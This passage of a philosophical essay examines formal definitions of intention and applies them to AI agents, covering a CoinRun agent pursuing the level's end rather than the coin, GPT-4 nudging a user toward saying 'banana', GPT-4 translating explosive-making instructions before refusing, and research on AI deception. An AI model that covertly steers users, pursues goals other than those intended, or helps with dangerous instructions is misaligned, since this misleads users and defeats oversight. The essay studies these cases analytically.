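There is better psychological evidence about intention now than there was about causation in 2010, though much of it concerns the word "intentionally". A survey also can't settle the normative question of whether people should blame someone for an accident, even if it finds that most people do.

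### Changing the model to save the definition

In *NRAC Panel Discussion on Theory Evaluation* (1997), the computer scientist Leora Morgenstern asked colleagues what makes a formal theory of everyday reasoning good. Pat Hayes answered that it seemed impossible to test a logic by itself, because whether a result looks intuitive depends as much on how someone encodes the example as on the logic. He added that a more ingenious person might always find an encoding that works.

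David Poole suggested a partial remedy in the same discussion. If a formal system is a language for building models, its designer should provide a manual for using it. One can then test whether people who follow the manual can get from an ordinary description of a problem to a solution. The same test would suit a definition of intention, but whoever proposes the definition would have to write the manual before seeing the verdicts.

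*Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) defends changing the model. In one of its examples, from Wolfgang Spohn, a switch connects a bulb to one of two power sources, A and B. Both sources are on, and the switch is set to B. Halpern and Pearl's definition counts A as a cause of the light, because A would have mattered if the switch had been set to A. That seems wrong, since A is disconnected.

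Halpern then describes a different device that obeys the same equation but uses B as the switch. When B is on, the bulb lights if either A or S (formerly the switch) is on. When B is off, the bulb lights only if A is on and S is off. Here he finds it reasonable to call A a cause. Since the equation is the same but the intuitions differ, he concludes that the small model leaves out something relevant. When he adds a variable for each way the bulb can light, the definition gives the expected answer for each device.

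His reply to the ranch example is similar. If the model has a variable for each voting rule, the three votes for the campfire are no longer causes of the round-up. He also rewrites the rules so that every possible combination of votes gives the same result as under the original rules, and argues that counting all five votes as causes is less strange under the new description.

Halpern sometimes keeps a model's counterintuitive verdict and changes the story so that the verdict makes sense. Ned Hall described a model in which a poor choice of variables makes one event a cause of an apparently unrelated one, and called the result "plainly silly". Halpern imagines officials who want to record how Betty and Edward vote. They ask Edward, but can learn only that Betty agrees with him. Edward's answer then helps cause what they write down about Betty, as Hall's model implies.

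These replies have some force, because if one model fits two stories that people judge differently, no definition that depends only on the model can match both judgements. The fault then isn't in the definition alone. But the argument doesn't determine which variables to add, and the modeller usually looks for them after seeing an unwelcome verdict. Halpern concedes that the variables he adds to Spohn's circuit may correspond to nothing physical in it.

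### Limits on adding variables

Without some restriction, this method could protect any definition. Halpern points out that one could make Billy's throw a cause of the bottle breaking by inventing a new route between them, and remarks that "this seems like cheating". He therefore requires a *conservative extension*. The new model may add variables, but it must agree with the old one about all the old variables under any intervention on them.

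Two of Halpern's theorems show that this is not enough. One concerns an example in which A loads a gun for B, who does not shoot, and a prisoner dies when C loads and fires a gun. An early version of Halpern and Pearl's definition counted A's loading as a cause of the death, so they tightened the definition. Halpern later proved that whenever the early version finds a single-factor cause that the tighter version rejects, some conservative extension of the model makes the early version reject it too. So no such example could have forced the change, provided that any added variable was acceptable.

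The verdict can also change back and forth forever as variables are added, according to the other theorem. Suppose a dog barks and a bell rings, and the two are unrelated. Now suppose the model includes another variable, *X*, that is in fact always 1, and the bell fails to ring only if *X* is 0 and the dog is silent. The dog and the bell remain unrelated as long as *X* is 1. But the definition lets us consider what would happen if *X* were 0, and the bell would then depend on the dog, so the bark becomes a cause. Another variable can cancel the effect of *X*, and the next can restore it.

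Halpern calls this "somewhat disconcerting". He responds by considering how *normal* each possibility is. The trick with *X* depends on a value that never normally occurs. If one considers only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened, and treats any departure of a new variable from its equation as abnormal, adding variables can't turn a single factor from a non-cause into a cause. It can still turn a cause into a non-cause, but that change is permanent. Halpern admits that the assumption is "clearly quite a strong one", and that modellers can abuse the choice of variables.

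He also mentions research on software errors in which the program's specification determines the variables, and some examples in that research require the tighter definition. Examples can therefore be grounds for choosing between definitions when something other than the desired verdict determines the model.

A conservative extension can be adapted to intention by also requiring the new model to preserve the agent's probabilities and reference set, and to preserve the agent's utilities whenever the new variables follow their equations. Under these conditions, adding variables can give an agent new intentions by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, but it can't remove any. An agent intends to affect a variable if it belongs to a minimal set of variables whose outcomes, if guaranteed, would take away the agent's reason to act. Guaranteeing the outcomes of old variables has the same effects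 in the new model, so every such set still meets this condition.

For example, when a student studies for good grades and a job, adding her sense of accomplishment to the model is a conservative extension, and it adds an intention to get the job. In the loop case, giving the hit its own variable removes the intention to kill the man, so it can't be a conservative extension. The two models differ on what would happen if the man survived.

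This gives some counterexamples more weight than others. If critics say the definition misses an intention, its defenders may be able to add a variable to the model. Adding variables this way won't help if critics say the definition finds an intention that isn't there, as with the recommender that supposedly intends its users to fall asleep. The modeller then has to replace the variable that leads to the disputed intention, which means admitting that the original model was wrong.

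Adding variables to a model can still produce absurd intentions. Suppose that, in the ordinary trolley case, a light on the switchboard comes on when the agent pulls the lever. The modeller assigns a utility of 0 to the strange possibility that the lever is untouched, the light is on and all six people die, and leaves every other utility unchanged. If both the light and the man's death were guaranteed, not pulling would be worth 0, which is better than the −1 for pulling. Neither guarantee alone would make not pulling better, so by the definition the agent intends the man's death.

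The remedy here is to require that the utilities be the agent's own, since no ordinary agent would like six deaths better because a light was on. The same requirement raises a doubt about the repair in the student's case, which works only if she would value a sense of accomplishment as much with bad grades as with good ones. A student who wants to *deserve* the feeling would value it less with bad grades, so the added variable may not save the definition for her.

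### The climber who had no alternative

Davidson's climber was so unnerved that he let go of the rope by accident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get the right verdict about him by shortening the list of actions available to him instead of adding a variable. They say that if he had stayed calm, he might have let go at the same moment intentionally, because he would have had other options.

Halpern's method of comparing two stories partly supports them. A climber who loses his grip and one who calmly lets go could have the same beliefs and preferences, yet people judge them differently, so the models of the two cases should differ somewhere. It doesn't follow that the models should differ in the list of actions. If "he had no alternative" just means "he didn't do it intentionally", putting that claim in the model only restates the intuition the model was supposed to explain.

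An independent test might be that an agent has no alternative when no new reason could change what he does. If someone shouted that rescuers would arrive in seconds, the calm climber would keep hold of the rope, while the unnerved one would drop it anyway.

It is unclear when to apply the test. Once the calm climber's fingers have started to open, he can't respond to a shout either, though he is letting go intentionally. The test can separate the two climbers only at the moment of decision, and the unnerved climber never made a decision. So the modeller must know whether a movement came from a decision before listing the alternatives, and that is most of what a definition of intended action should explain.

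Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could treat the available choices as an input, like the equations. This would hardly weaken their definition of intended *outcomes*, which concerns what someone who made a choice was trying to achieve. But the climber example would then not be evidence for their definition of intended *actions*, because the modeller would have supplied the answer.

### Hoping to win

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that when an action's result is uncertain, people often say that someone "hopes" for a result that their definition counts as intended. It sounds strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win $5,000,000, or that a doctor intends to cure a cancer patient with an operation that has a 30% chance of success.

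Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and has a one in five million chance of winning 5,000,000, so the prize adds 1 to its expected value. The buyer also values the enjoyment of the draw at 1.5. Buying is then worth 1 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5, and not buying is worth 0. If she would receive the ticket's winnings even without buying it, not buying would be worth 1, more than buying. By the definition, she therefore intends to affect whether she wins, and because winning is the best result, she intends to win.

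"In order to" is closer to what the definition picks out than "hopes", since people also hope for things they do nothing about, such as sunshine on a wedding day. It is natural to say that she bought the ticket partly in order to win, however small her chances.

Requiring an intended outcome to be likely would bring the definition closer to ordinary usage. But an assassin who fires from a great distance may have no better chance of success than someone with a lottery ticket, and a theory of responsibility that denied he intended to kill would be a poor one. A definition meant for judging blame therefore has good reason to include unlikely outcomes and accept the odd verdict that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win, much as biologists accept that whales are not fish. People who adopt the definition can still say in conversation that the buyer "hopes" to win, just as, in Pinder's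 example, a physicist who has replaced "warmer" with "temperature" at work can still use "warmer" to compare the potatoes and the carrots at dinner.

The concession does reveal a more serious problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that if we think in terms of hope, we might count all reasonably good outcomes and not just the best one. The lottery buyer would be happy with any prize over $10,000, and the doctor with ten years of remission. People who do harm can also be satisfied with less than the outcome they most want. Suppose an attacker would most like his victim dead but would be nearly as pleased to cripple him, and a single variable records whether the victim dies, is crippled or escapes. Under the definition, the attacker intends only the death, so if the victim is crippled, the attacker did not intend that injury. This is the wrong answer for a theory of responsibility, and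 an intuition about this case counts against the definition even if the definition began as a stipulation.

### The chairman again

Most people say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition he did not intend the harm. The definition still describes what people mean by "intention" well in this case, because most people also deny that harming the environment was his intention.

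A modeller could try to match people's use of "intentionally" too by describing the chairman's action as "harming the environment for profit" instead of "starting the programme". That was the best action available to him, so it would meet the definition of an intended action. But the same change would turn the action in the other story into "helping the environment for profit", which would also count as intended. People mostly deny that he helped intentionally, so the change would remove the mismatch in the first story but create one in the second.

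The misfit may not matter much for assigning blame, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blame without reference to intention. An agent's degree of blameworthiness for an outcome depends on how much more likely the action made that outcome than some alternative would have, and is lower if that alternative would have been costly. If the programme was certain to harm the environment, and the environment would otherwise have been safe, the chairman's degree of blameworthiness is 1, the maximum, unless refusing would have cost him more than going ahead.

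They treat praise differently from blame, setting an agent's praiseworthiness for an unintended outcome at 0 because people don't usually praise someone for a result he didn't intend. The chairman therefore gets full blame for the harm and no praise for the help. This roughly matches Knobe's results, where people assigned much blame and little praise. The theory reproduces that pattern without counting the harm as intended.

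The mismatch would matter more if a law punished only harms that people cause intentionally. Jurors who used "intentionally" as Knobe's participants did would convict the chairman, while a court that applied the definition would acquit him. To justify the acquittal, the court would need a reason to prefer the definition to the jurors' understanding, beyond the fact that it was stipulated.

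## From a verdict in the model to a claim about a real agent

A court that acquitted the chairman on the strength of a calculation would be drawing a conclusion about a man from a model of him. Anyone who applies a formal definition to a real person or program takes the same step. When the calculation finds an intention, the argument runs:

1. In model *M*, definition *D* implies that the agent intends the outcome.
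2. *M* represents the agent and the situation well enough for this question.
3. The agent is of the kind that *D* assumes, such as one that always picks an action with the highest expected utility.
4. *D* picks out the kind of intention that matters here, whether for blame, a criminal charge or a prediction.
5. So the agent intends the outcome, in the sense that matters here.

Anyone can check the first premise by arithmetic. The other three are claims about the agent, or about what we need the word "intends" for, and no calculation inside the model supports them.

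The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. One can deny that the agent on the loop intends the man's death by arguing that a model with one variable for the hit and the death misrepresents what the agent believes. In Austin's case, one can argue that he took the second ice cream against his own judgement, so a definition for people who do what they judge best doesn't apply to him. Others may accept the model and the assumptions but deny that the definition captures the relevant concept. Ashton grants that counterfactual definitions don't count the deaths on the bombed plane as directly intended, and concludes that the law needs oblique intent as well.

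A verdict can also be evidence against the definition. An attacker hoped to kill his victim but crippled him instead, and the definition implies that he did not intend the injury. If we are more confident that he did intend it than that the definition is right, we may reject the definition. This is reasonable only if we are also confident that the model is right and that the attacker fits the assumptions, since an error in either could explain the wrong verdict.

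Each of these replies commits us to something further. A critic who blames the model has to say which variable, probability or utility is wrong, and correct the same mistake in examples where it led to a welcome answer. If we accept that the agent on the loop intends the hit but not the death, we also predict that a guaranteed hit would change the agent's choice and a guaranteed death would not. If the purpose was to assign blame, we must also be ready to blame the agent for the hit in a way that we don't for the death.

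Philosophers of science have studied such arguments in other fields. Chris Swoyer called them *surrogative reasoning*, in which we reason about a stand-in and apply the conclusion to what it stands for. This works when the parts of the stand-in are related to each other in the same way as the parts of the real thing. For intention, the model has to preserve the relation between what is guaranteed and what the agent chooses.

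Robert Sugden treats an economic model as an imaginary but credible world. On his view, the inference from the model to the real world is inductive, and it is stronger the more alike the two are. Nancy Cartwright is more cautious, because a rigorous result may depend on details included only to make the derivation possible. The loop case supports her concern, since the verdict that the agent intends the hit depends on a tie at −1. If the agent took the slightest pleasure in pulling levers, pulling would be worth a little more than −1, and the hit would count as a side effect.

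Timothy Williamson argues that philosophers should treat models as scientists do, and respond to a counterexample by building a better model instead of giving up at once. This approach suits research better than a trial, where one false verdict from a model can lead to a conviction.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

The second premise is especially hard to establish for a program whose beliefs and wishes nobody has written down. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural definition that doesn't mention utilities. The observer starts with a causal model of the agent's real environment, guarantees an outcome, and checks whether the agent behaves differently.

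In the formal version, a *policy oracle* Γ gives the policy the agent would follow under each possible intervention. Let π = Γ(*M*) be its policy when nobody intervenes. The behavioural definition keeps the sets of variables *Y* and settings from their first definition, which they call *subjective*, and the rule that no smaller sets will do. But it is no longer enough for a guarantee to make some alternative at least as good for the agent. The agent has to switch:

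Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M*; *Y* as under π in those settings)

An observer who knew nothing about what the trolley driver wanted could clear the five people off the track while the driver watched, then see whether he still steered towards the one man.

Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the agent meets two conditions. It must be *robustly optimal*, meaning its policy has the highest expected utility under every intervention, and it must follow π instead of an alternative only when π is strictly better.

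The proof uses the fact that guaranteeing results π would have produced anyway doesn't change what π is worth. So if an optimal agent switches, the guarantee must have made the alternative at least as good as π, as the subjective definition requires. Conversely, if a guarantee makes an alternative better than π, an optimal agent switches to it. The second condition covers ties. Without it, an agent on the loop who kept pulling the lever out of habit when both choices were worth −1 would show no change, and the observer would miss the intention to hit the man.

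Robust optimality is a strong assumption, because the agent has to notice interventions and respond to them in the best way, even if it has never met them before. A driver who didn't see the five leave the track would still steer away from that track, and the observer would wrongly conclude that he wasn't trying to save them. The theorem also uses a single model for the environment and the agent's beliefs, so it doesn't cover an agent with false beliefs, such as Louis when he fails to recognise his uncle. With the behavioural definition, the observer therefore doesn't have to know how the agent sees the world, but does have to assume that the agent sees it correctly.

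It is also unclear what counts as a change of policy. A thermostat switches the heater off when sunshine warms the room, but it is still following the same rule. If its policy is that rule, the policy never changes and the thermostat intends nothing, but if its policy is what it does in given conditions, the policy changes and the thermostat intends the room to be warm. A trained program usually has a fixed rule too, for turning inputs into outputs, so it has intentions under the definition only on the second interpretation. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition may ascribe intentions to a very broad range of systems. They think the ascription is more appropriate the better one can model the system as maximising utility.

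### The coin, the banana and the key

They first applied the definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a videogame in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. Researchers had trained one agent only on levels with the coin at the far right. When they put the coin in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level. By the definition, it had not been running there to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, no longer ran to the end when the coin was in front of it, so it had intended to get the coin.

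The verdict about the first agent needs qualifying because an agent can have two reasons for running to the end, each sufficient, just as Louis had two victims in mind. Suppose the coin and the end of the level are worth 5 each and the run costs 1. With the coin guaranteed, running is worth 9 and staying put is worth 5, so the agent still runs. Ward and colleagues say that checking every combination of outcomes is infeasible, and claim only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself. The missing evidence comes from other parts of the level, where the agent also ignored coins. An agent that valued them at 5 would have gone a little out of its way for one.

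An agent that learns by trial and error may have no model of the world, only a rule that links situations to actions. Ashton and Franklin argue that it can still have intentions if we consider it together with the environment that trained it. They mention a test from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, under which an agent intends an effect if it would consider the action a failure without that effect. They also suggest that an agent could be said to desire whatever it is directly rewarded for.

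That suggestion leads to the opposite verdict on the first CoinRun agent, since the game's goal was to get the coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour there could not show which of the two it was pursuing. Its behaviour on new levels is better evidence, because an agent can learn to pursue something other than what its designers meant to reward.

In 2024 Ward and colleagues also applied the definition to GPT-4 by adding guarantees to its prompts. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency services and not self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the definition, GPT-4 had intended the user to seek medical help.

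In another demonstration, the prompt gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user then suggested a banana, it agreed and stopped hinting, but if the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting. So it intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple". When the prompt added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 hinted at monkeys until the user said the word, then moved on. This fits the idea that agents intend the means to their goals.

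These are single exchanges, and a language model's reply can depend on small details of wording. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 is roughly robustly optimal because it adapts to many tasks, from programming to translation. But the theorem requires the same goals across tasks, and a model can be good at many tasks without pursuing the same goals in all of them.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigated small mazes drawn in text over many runs. The model fetched the key in every run when a locked door blocked the way to the goal, but in only 17% of runs when the researchers removed the door. Removing the door guarantees an open path, so by the behavioural definition the model had fetched the key in order to open the way.

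The 17% is hard to interpret under a yes-or-no definition. The model still seems to have been somewhat drawn to the key when it was useless, since 75% of its wrong moves in the maze without a door were towards it. In a maze with two equally short routes, one of them past a useless key, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. Read strictly, the definition counts any change of policy, so a drop from 100% to 99% would show an intention just as a drop to 17% would. The definition doesn't specify how large a change should count, so an observer has to decide.

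Arghal and colleagues think that behaviour alone is not enough to identify an agent's goals. An agent may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability, and an agent with unwanted goals may behave well during testing. They therefore trained *probes*, which are programs that read information out of a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the agent and the goal, and plans several steps ahead. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This is direct evidence for the second premise, because a model that walks into a wall may be moving sensibly towards where its map places the goal.

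### The translated instructions

Ward and colleagues end with a case that is a problem for their definition. GPT-4 translates French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English when a user asks, but refuses when the user adds "I already know how to make C-4". The added sentence guarantees that the user knows how to make C-4, and GPT-4 then stops translating. Applied naively, the definition therefore implies that GPT-4 translated the text so that the user would know how to make an explosive.

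They offer two readings. The first is that the verdict is wrong because the observer has mistaken how GPT-4 represented the situation. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it. The second is that GPT-4 knew the instructions were for C-4, but its training had made it pursue both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the mention of C-4 made harmlessness outweigh helpfulness. In that case, they say, the verdict may be right, and GPT-4 may have intentionally taught the user to make C-4.

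The second reading supports the verdict less than this suggests. The proof that a switch reveals an intention assumes that the guarantee doesn't change the value of the original policy. If the added sentence made translating seem worse, that assumption fails, and the refusal is no evidence of what the translation was for. GPT-4 could have been trying only to provide the translation, with the user's knowledge as a side effect. The wording of the refusal fits this reading better. A teacher who learns that a pupil already knows the lesson would say there is no need to go on, but GPT-4 apologised and said it couldn't help.

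A simpler explanation may be that GPT-4 refused because the name "C-4" appeared in the user's English. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that language models vary in whether they refuse a request after reasoning about it or just react to a trigger.

The added sentence is a problem because it both guarantees the user's knowledge and names the explosive. Further prompts could separate the two. The table gives the response each explanation predicts.

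| Prompt | GPT-4 wanted the user to know | GPT-4 had not recognised the recipe | Naming C-4 shifted its goals | GPT-4 reacts to the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text; the user already knows everything in it, but doesn't name C-4 | Declines as unnecessary | Translates | Translates | Translates |
| Same text; the user names C-4 and doesn't know how to make it | Translates | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
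| A cake recipe; the user already knows how to make C-4 | Translates | Translates | Translates | Refuses |
| Same text; GPT-4 must also file it under a subject heading | "Explosives", and translates | Wrong heading, or refuses | "Explosives", and translates | Translates |

If GPT-4 translated the text for a user who already knew its contents, and refused when a user who didn't know them mentioned C-4, this would count against the naive verdict but not quite refute it. GPT-4 might have had a second reason to translate, such as pleasing the user. If each reason was sufficient on its own, GPT-4 would still translate when the outcome behind one of them was already guaranteed.

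The subject heading is meant to distinguish between the two readings that Ward and colleagues propose. If GPT-4 filed the text under "Explosives" and still translated it, then recognising the recipe was not enough to make it refuse, and the first reading would be wrong. A refusal would be less informative, because the request for a heading might itself have made GPT-4 notice what the text was, or might have shifted its goals.

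To avoid that problem, researchers could use a probe during the original request to check, without asking the model, whether it represents the text as being about explosives. They could then change that representation and see whether the response changes. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses similar interventions on a model's written reasoning or internal activity to find out what affects its choice of action. Such a study requires access to the model's internals, so it could show which explanation is right for that model but not for GPT-4 in 2024.

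### A killing with a backup plan

Unlike Ward and colleagues, who hesitate over an unwelcome verdict, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept one about an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Black wants Jones to kill Smith and waits to see whether Jones will poison Smith's drink. If Jones doesn't, Black will hand him a loaded gun and persuade him to shoot Smith. Jones poisons the drink unprompted, and Smith dies.

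By their definitions, Jones caused the death and, on natural assumptions about his wishes, intended it. But his degree of blameworthiness depends on how much more likely he made the death. If Black was certain to succeed, Smith would have died whatever Jones did at the start, so Jones raised the probability of death by 1 − 1 = 0 and has no blameworthiness for a death he intentionally caused.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable. They compare Jones to someone who votes for a candidate whom the army would install anyway. They add that nobody could be certain the army would succeed, and that the voter is more blameworthy the less likely the army is to succeed.

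The uncertainty of real backup plans does little to make the verdict acceptable. It means that nobody in Jones's position would have a blameworthiness of exactly zero. But if Black would succeed 99 times in 100, Jones's blameworthiness is still only 0.01, and few people would think a poisoner almost blameless because someone else was ready to talk him into a shooting.

The choice of whose probabilities to use matters more. In many versions of the story, Jones doesn't know that Black exists. He believes Smith will live unless Jones poisons him, so Jones's blameworthiness is 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't always want to use the agent's own probabilities, because a drunk driver may think an accident unlikely, and a lazy doctor who skipped the warnings may think a drug safe. For the doctor, they use the probabilities he would have had if he had read the literature. Jones had no reason to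 suspect Black, so that standard also gives 1. We get zero only if we use the probabilities of someone who knows about Black, and it is hard to see why that person's knowledge should excuse Jones.

The reply doesn't help if Jones knows about Black's plan and is sure that it would work. A modeller could then define the outcome as "Smith dies of poison", which Jones did make more likely. But almost any action makes a difference to an outcome described in enough detail, so the modeller would need a limit on how much detail to allow. Without one, it seems better to conclude that the definition of blameworthiness is wrong about such cases. The definition of intention still correctly implies that Jones intended the death, so someone can accept a verdict about intention and still lack a verdict about blame.

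### Whether there is an intention to find

Some philosophers think that language models have no intentions, so they would reject the argument before anyone ran an experiment. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that an agent is morally responsible only if it can commit itself to its actions and regard them as its own. Its thoughts must also be about things in a way that matters to the agent itself. A thermometer that shows 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if the number is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but not mistaken. In Keshet's view, a language model's words are likewise about things only because people read them that way, and drawing the next word at random from a learned distribution is not a choice.

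If Keshet is right, the fourth premise fails for blame, because whatever satisfies the definition in a language model is not what makes people blameworthy. The premise could still hold for prediction. A company can use the behavioural test to find out whether its program will stop urging customers to subscribe once they have subscribed, without supposing that the program regards its actions as its own.

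Keshet's case relies heavily on how the models work, which can't settle the matter alone. Keshet allows that a physical process could give rise to thoughts that are meaningful for the thinker, so describing the process as statistical isn't enough. Keshet would have to show that no statistical process can also amount to responding to reasons.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue more narrowly that language models lack intentions to convey a particular meaning. Such an intention determines, for example, whether someone who says that a bat is stuck in the window means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reason is that all the models' training concerns which pieces of text follow which. If the models intend anything, they argue, it is to predict the missing piece.

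The banana demonstration can't refute this, because a program that only predicted what a banana-seeking assistant would write would also drop hints and then stop. But inferring an agent's intentions from its training is risky. Smith and colleagues compare the idea that a language model wants to reduce its errors in training to the idea that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness. Evolution favours fitness, but animals don't particularly think about it. The maps and plans that Arghal and colleagues found also suggest that a model can learn more about a situation than which symbols tend to go together, although their maze was made of symbols.

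One can also deny that there is anything further to find. Smith and colleagues adopt a version of Dennett's *intentional stance*, on which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. Keshet objects that a useful prediction doesn't make the belief meaningful for the system. But anyone who accepts the intentional stance can test the second premise, because they count a model of an agent as good enough if it predicts what the agent does when circumstances change.

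The test may not single out one model. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two lets us make good guesses about the third. We can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, and infer its beliefs from its actions. With language models, we are often unsure of both the beliefs and the desires. In the C-4 case, for example, either a new belief about the text or a new balance of goals would explain the refusal equally well. A prompt meant only to guarantee an outcome may also change what the language model believes, or invite it to play a part.

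Even a model that has predicted everything so far may fail later. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) defends the stance as an account of what people mean by an agent. In the comments, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that the stance doesn't explain why predictions that worked in familiar settings should keep working in new ones. jbkjr agreed that this takes further assumptions about how the system works inside. For example, someone who assumed that the first CoinRun agent wanted coins would have predicted its route correctly as long as the coin stayed at the end of the level, but not after the coin moved.

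### Using the definitions and avoiding them

Much of the recent work relevant to these definitions is about deception, which people usually take to require an intention. Some researchers define it without intention. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) counts behaviour as deceptive if it leads others to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the AI system, whether or not the system has anything like a mental state. This rejects the fourth premise, since harm to the person deceived doesn't depend on what the system intended. But judging whether an outcome benefits a system requires knowing its objectives, which raises many of the same difficulties.

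*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) accepts behavioural definitions for studying such harms but also asks whether deception explains why the model selected the behaviour. For example, a model may repeat a popular misconception only because the false sentence was the more likely continuation given its training. The paper's question is close to the one Ward and colleagues ask about reasons for acting. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) advises caution with words like "deception" unless experiments can establish that the system internally represents the facts accurately while it misleads someone.

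Others keep the mental vocabulary but stipulate a weaker meaning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* uses "belief", "preference" and "commitment" as operational descriptions of measured behaviour and internal representations. If "intends" is used only in that sense, even Keshet could accept that GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana". Blaming GPT-4 would then require a separate argument that intention in this weaker sense deserves blame.

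*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no question with a score. Evaluators rate a system from 0 to 4 on five criteria (purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence), and the average places it on one of five levels. Higher levels call for stricter human oversight. A hypothetical program that drafts contracts scores about 3.0, placing it on level 3, the second highest. Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the scale.

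The score describes a system in general, so it can't show whether the contract program intended a particular clause to harm a client. Because the score is an average, a system with no foresight and top marks for everything else would score (4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 4)/5 = 3.2 and also reach level 3, though on most definitions an agent can't intend a result it can't foresee.

*Towards Responsible AI* addresses the question about a particular outcome more directly, with a method for investigating an agent after it has caused harm. Investigators calculate an *intention quotient* by asking what the agent could have done differently. They then vary the events to see what the agent would have done in other situations, until they are confident enough of the answer or reach a set limit. The thesis tries this method on several driving agents in the same traffic scenario.

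The answer could matter in law. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023), an earlier paper on the method, calls it plausible that makers of agents that harm people intentionally should face a higher standard of accountability than makers of agents that do so negligently or by accident. Keshet's objection doesn't apply here, because the blame falls on the manufacturer and the car needn't be capable of bearing any. But it is less clear that a manufacturer's liability should depend much on whether the harm was intended or a side effect. A car that passes dangerously close to pedestrians to save time isn't trying to hit anyone, but its maker had as much reason to prevent that behaviour as if the car were trying to hit them.
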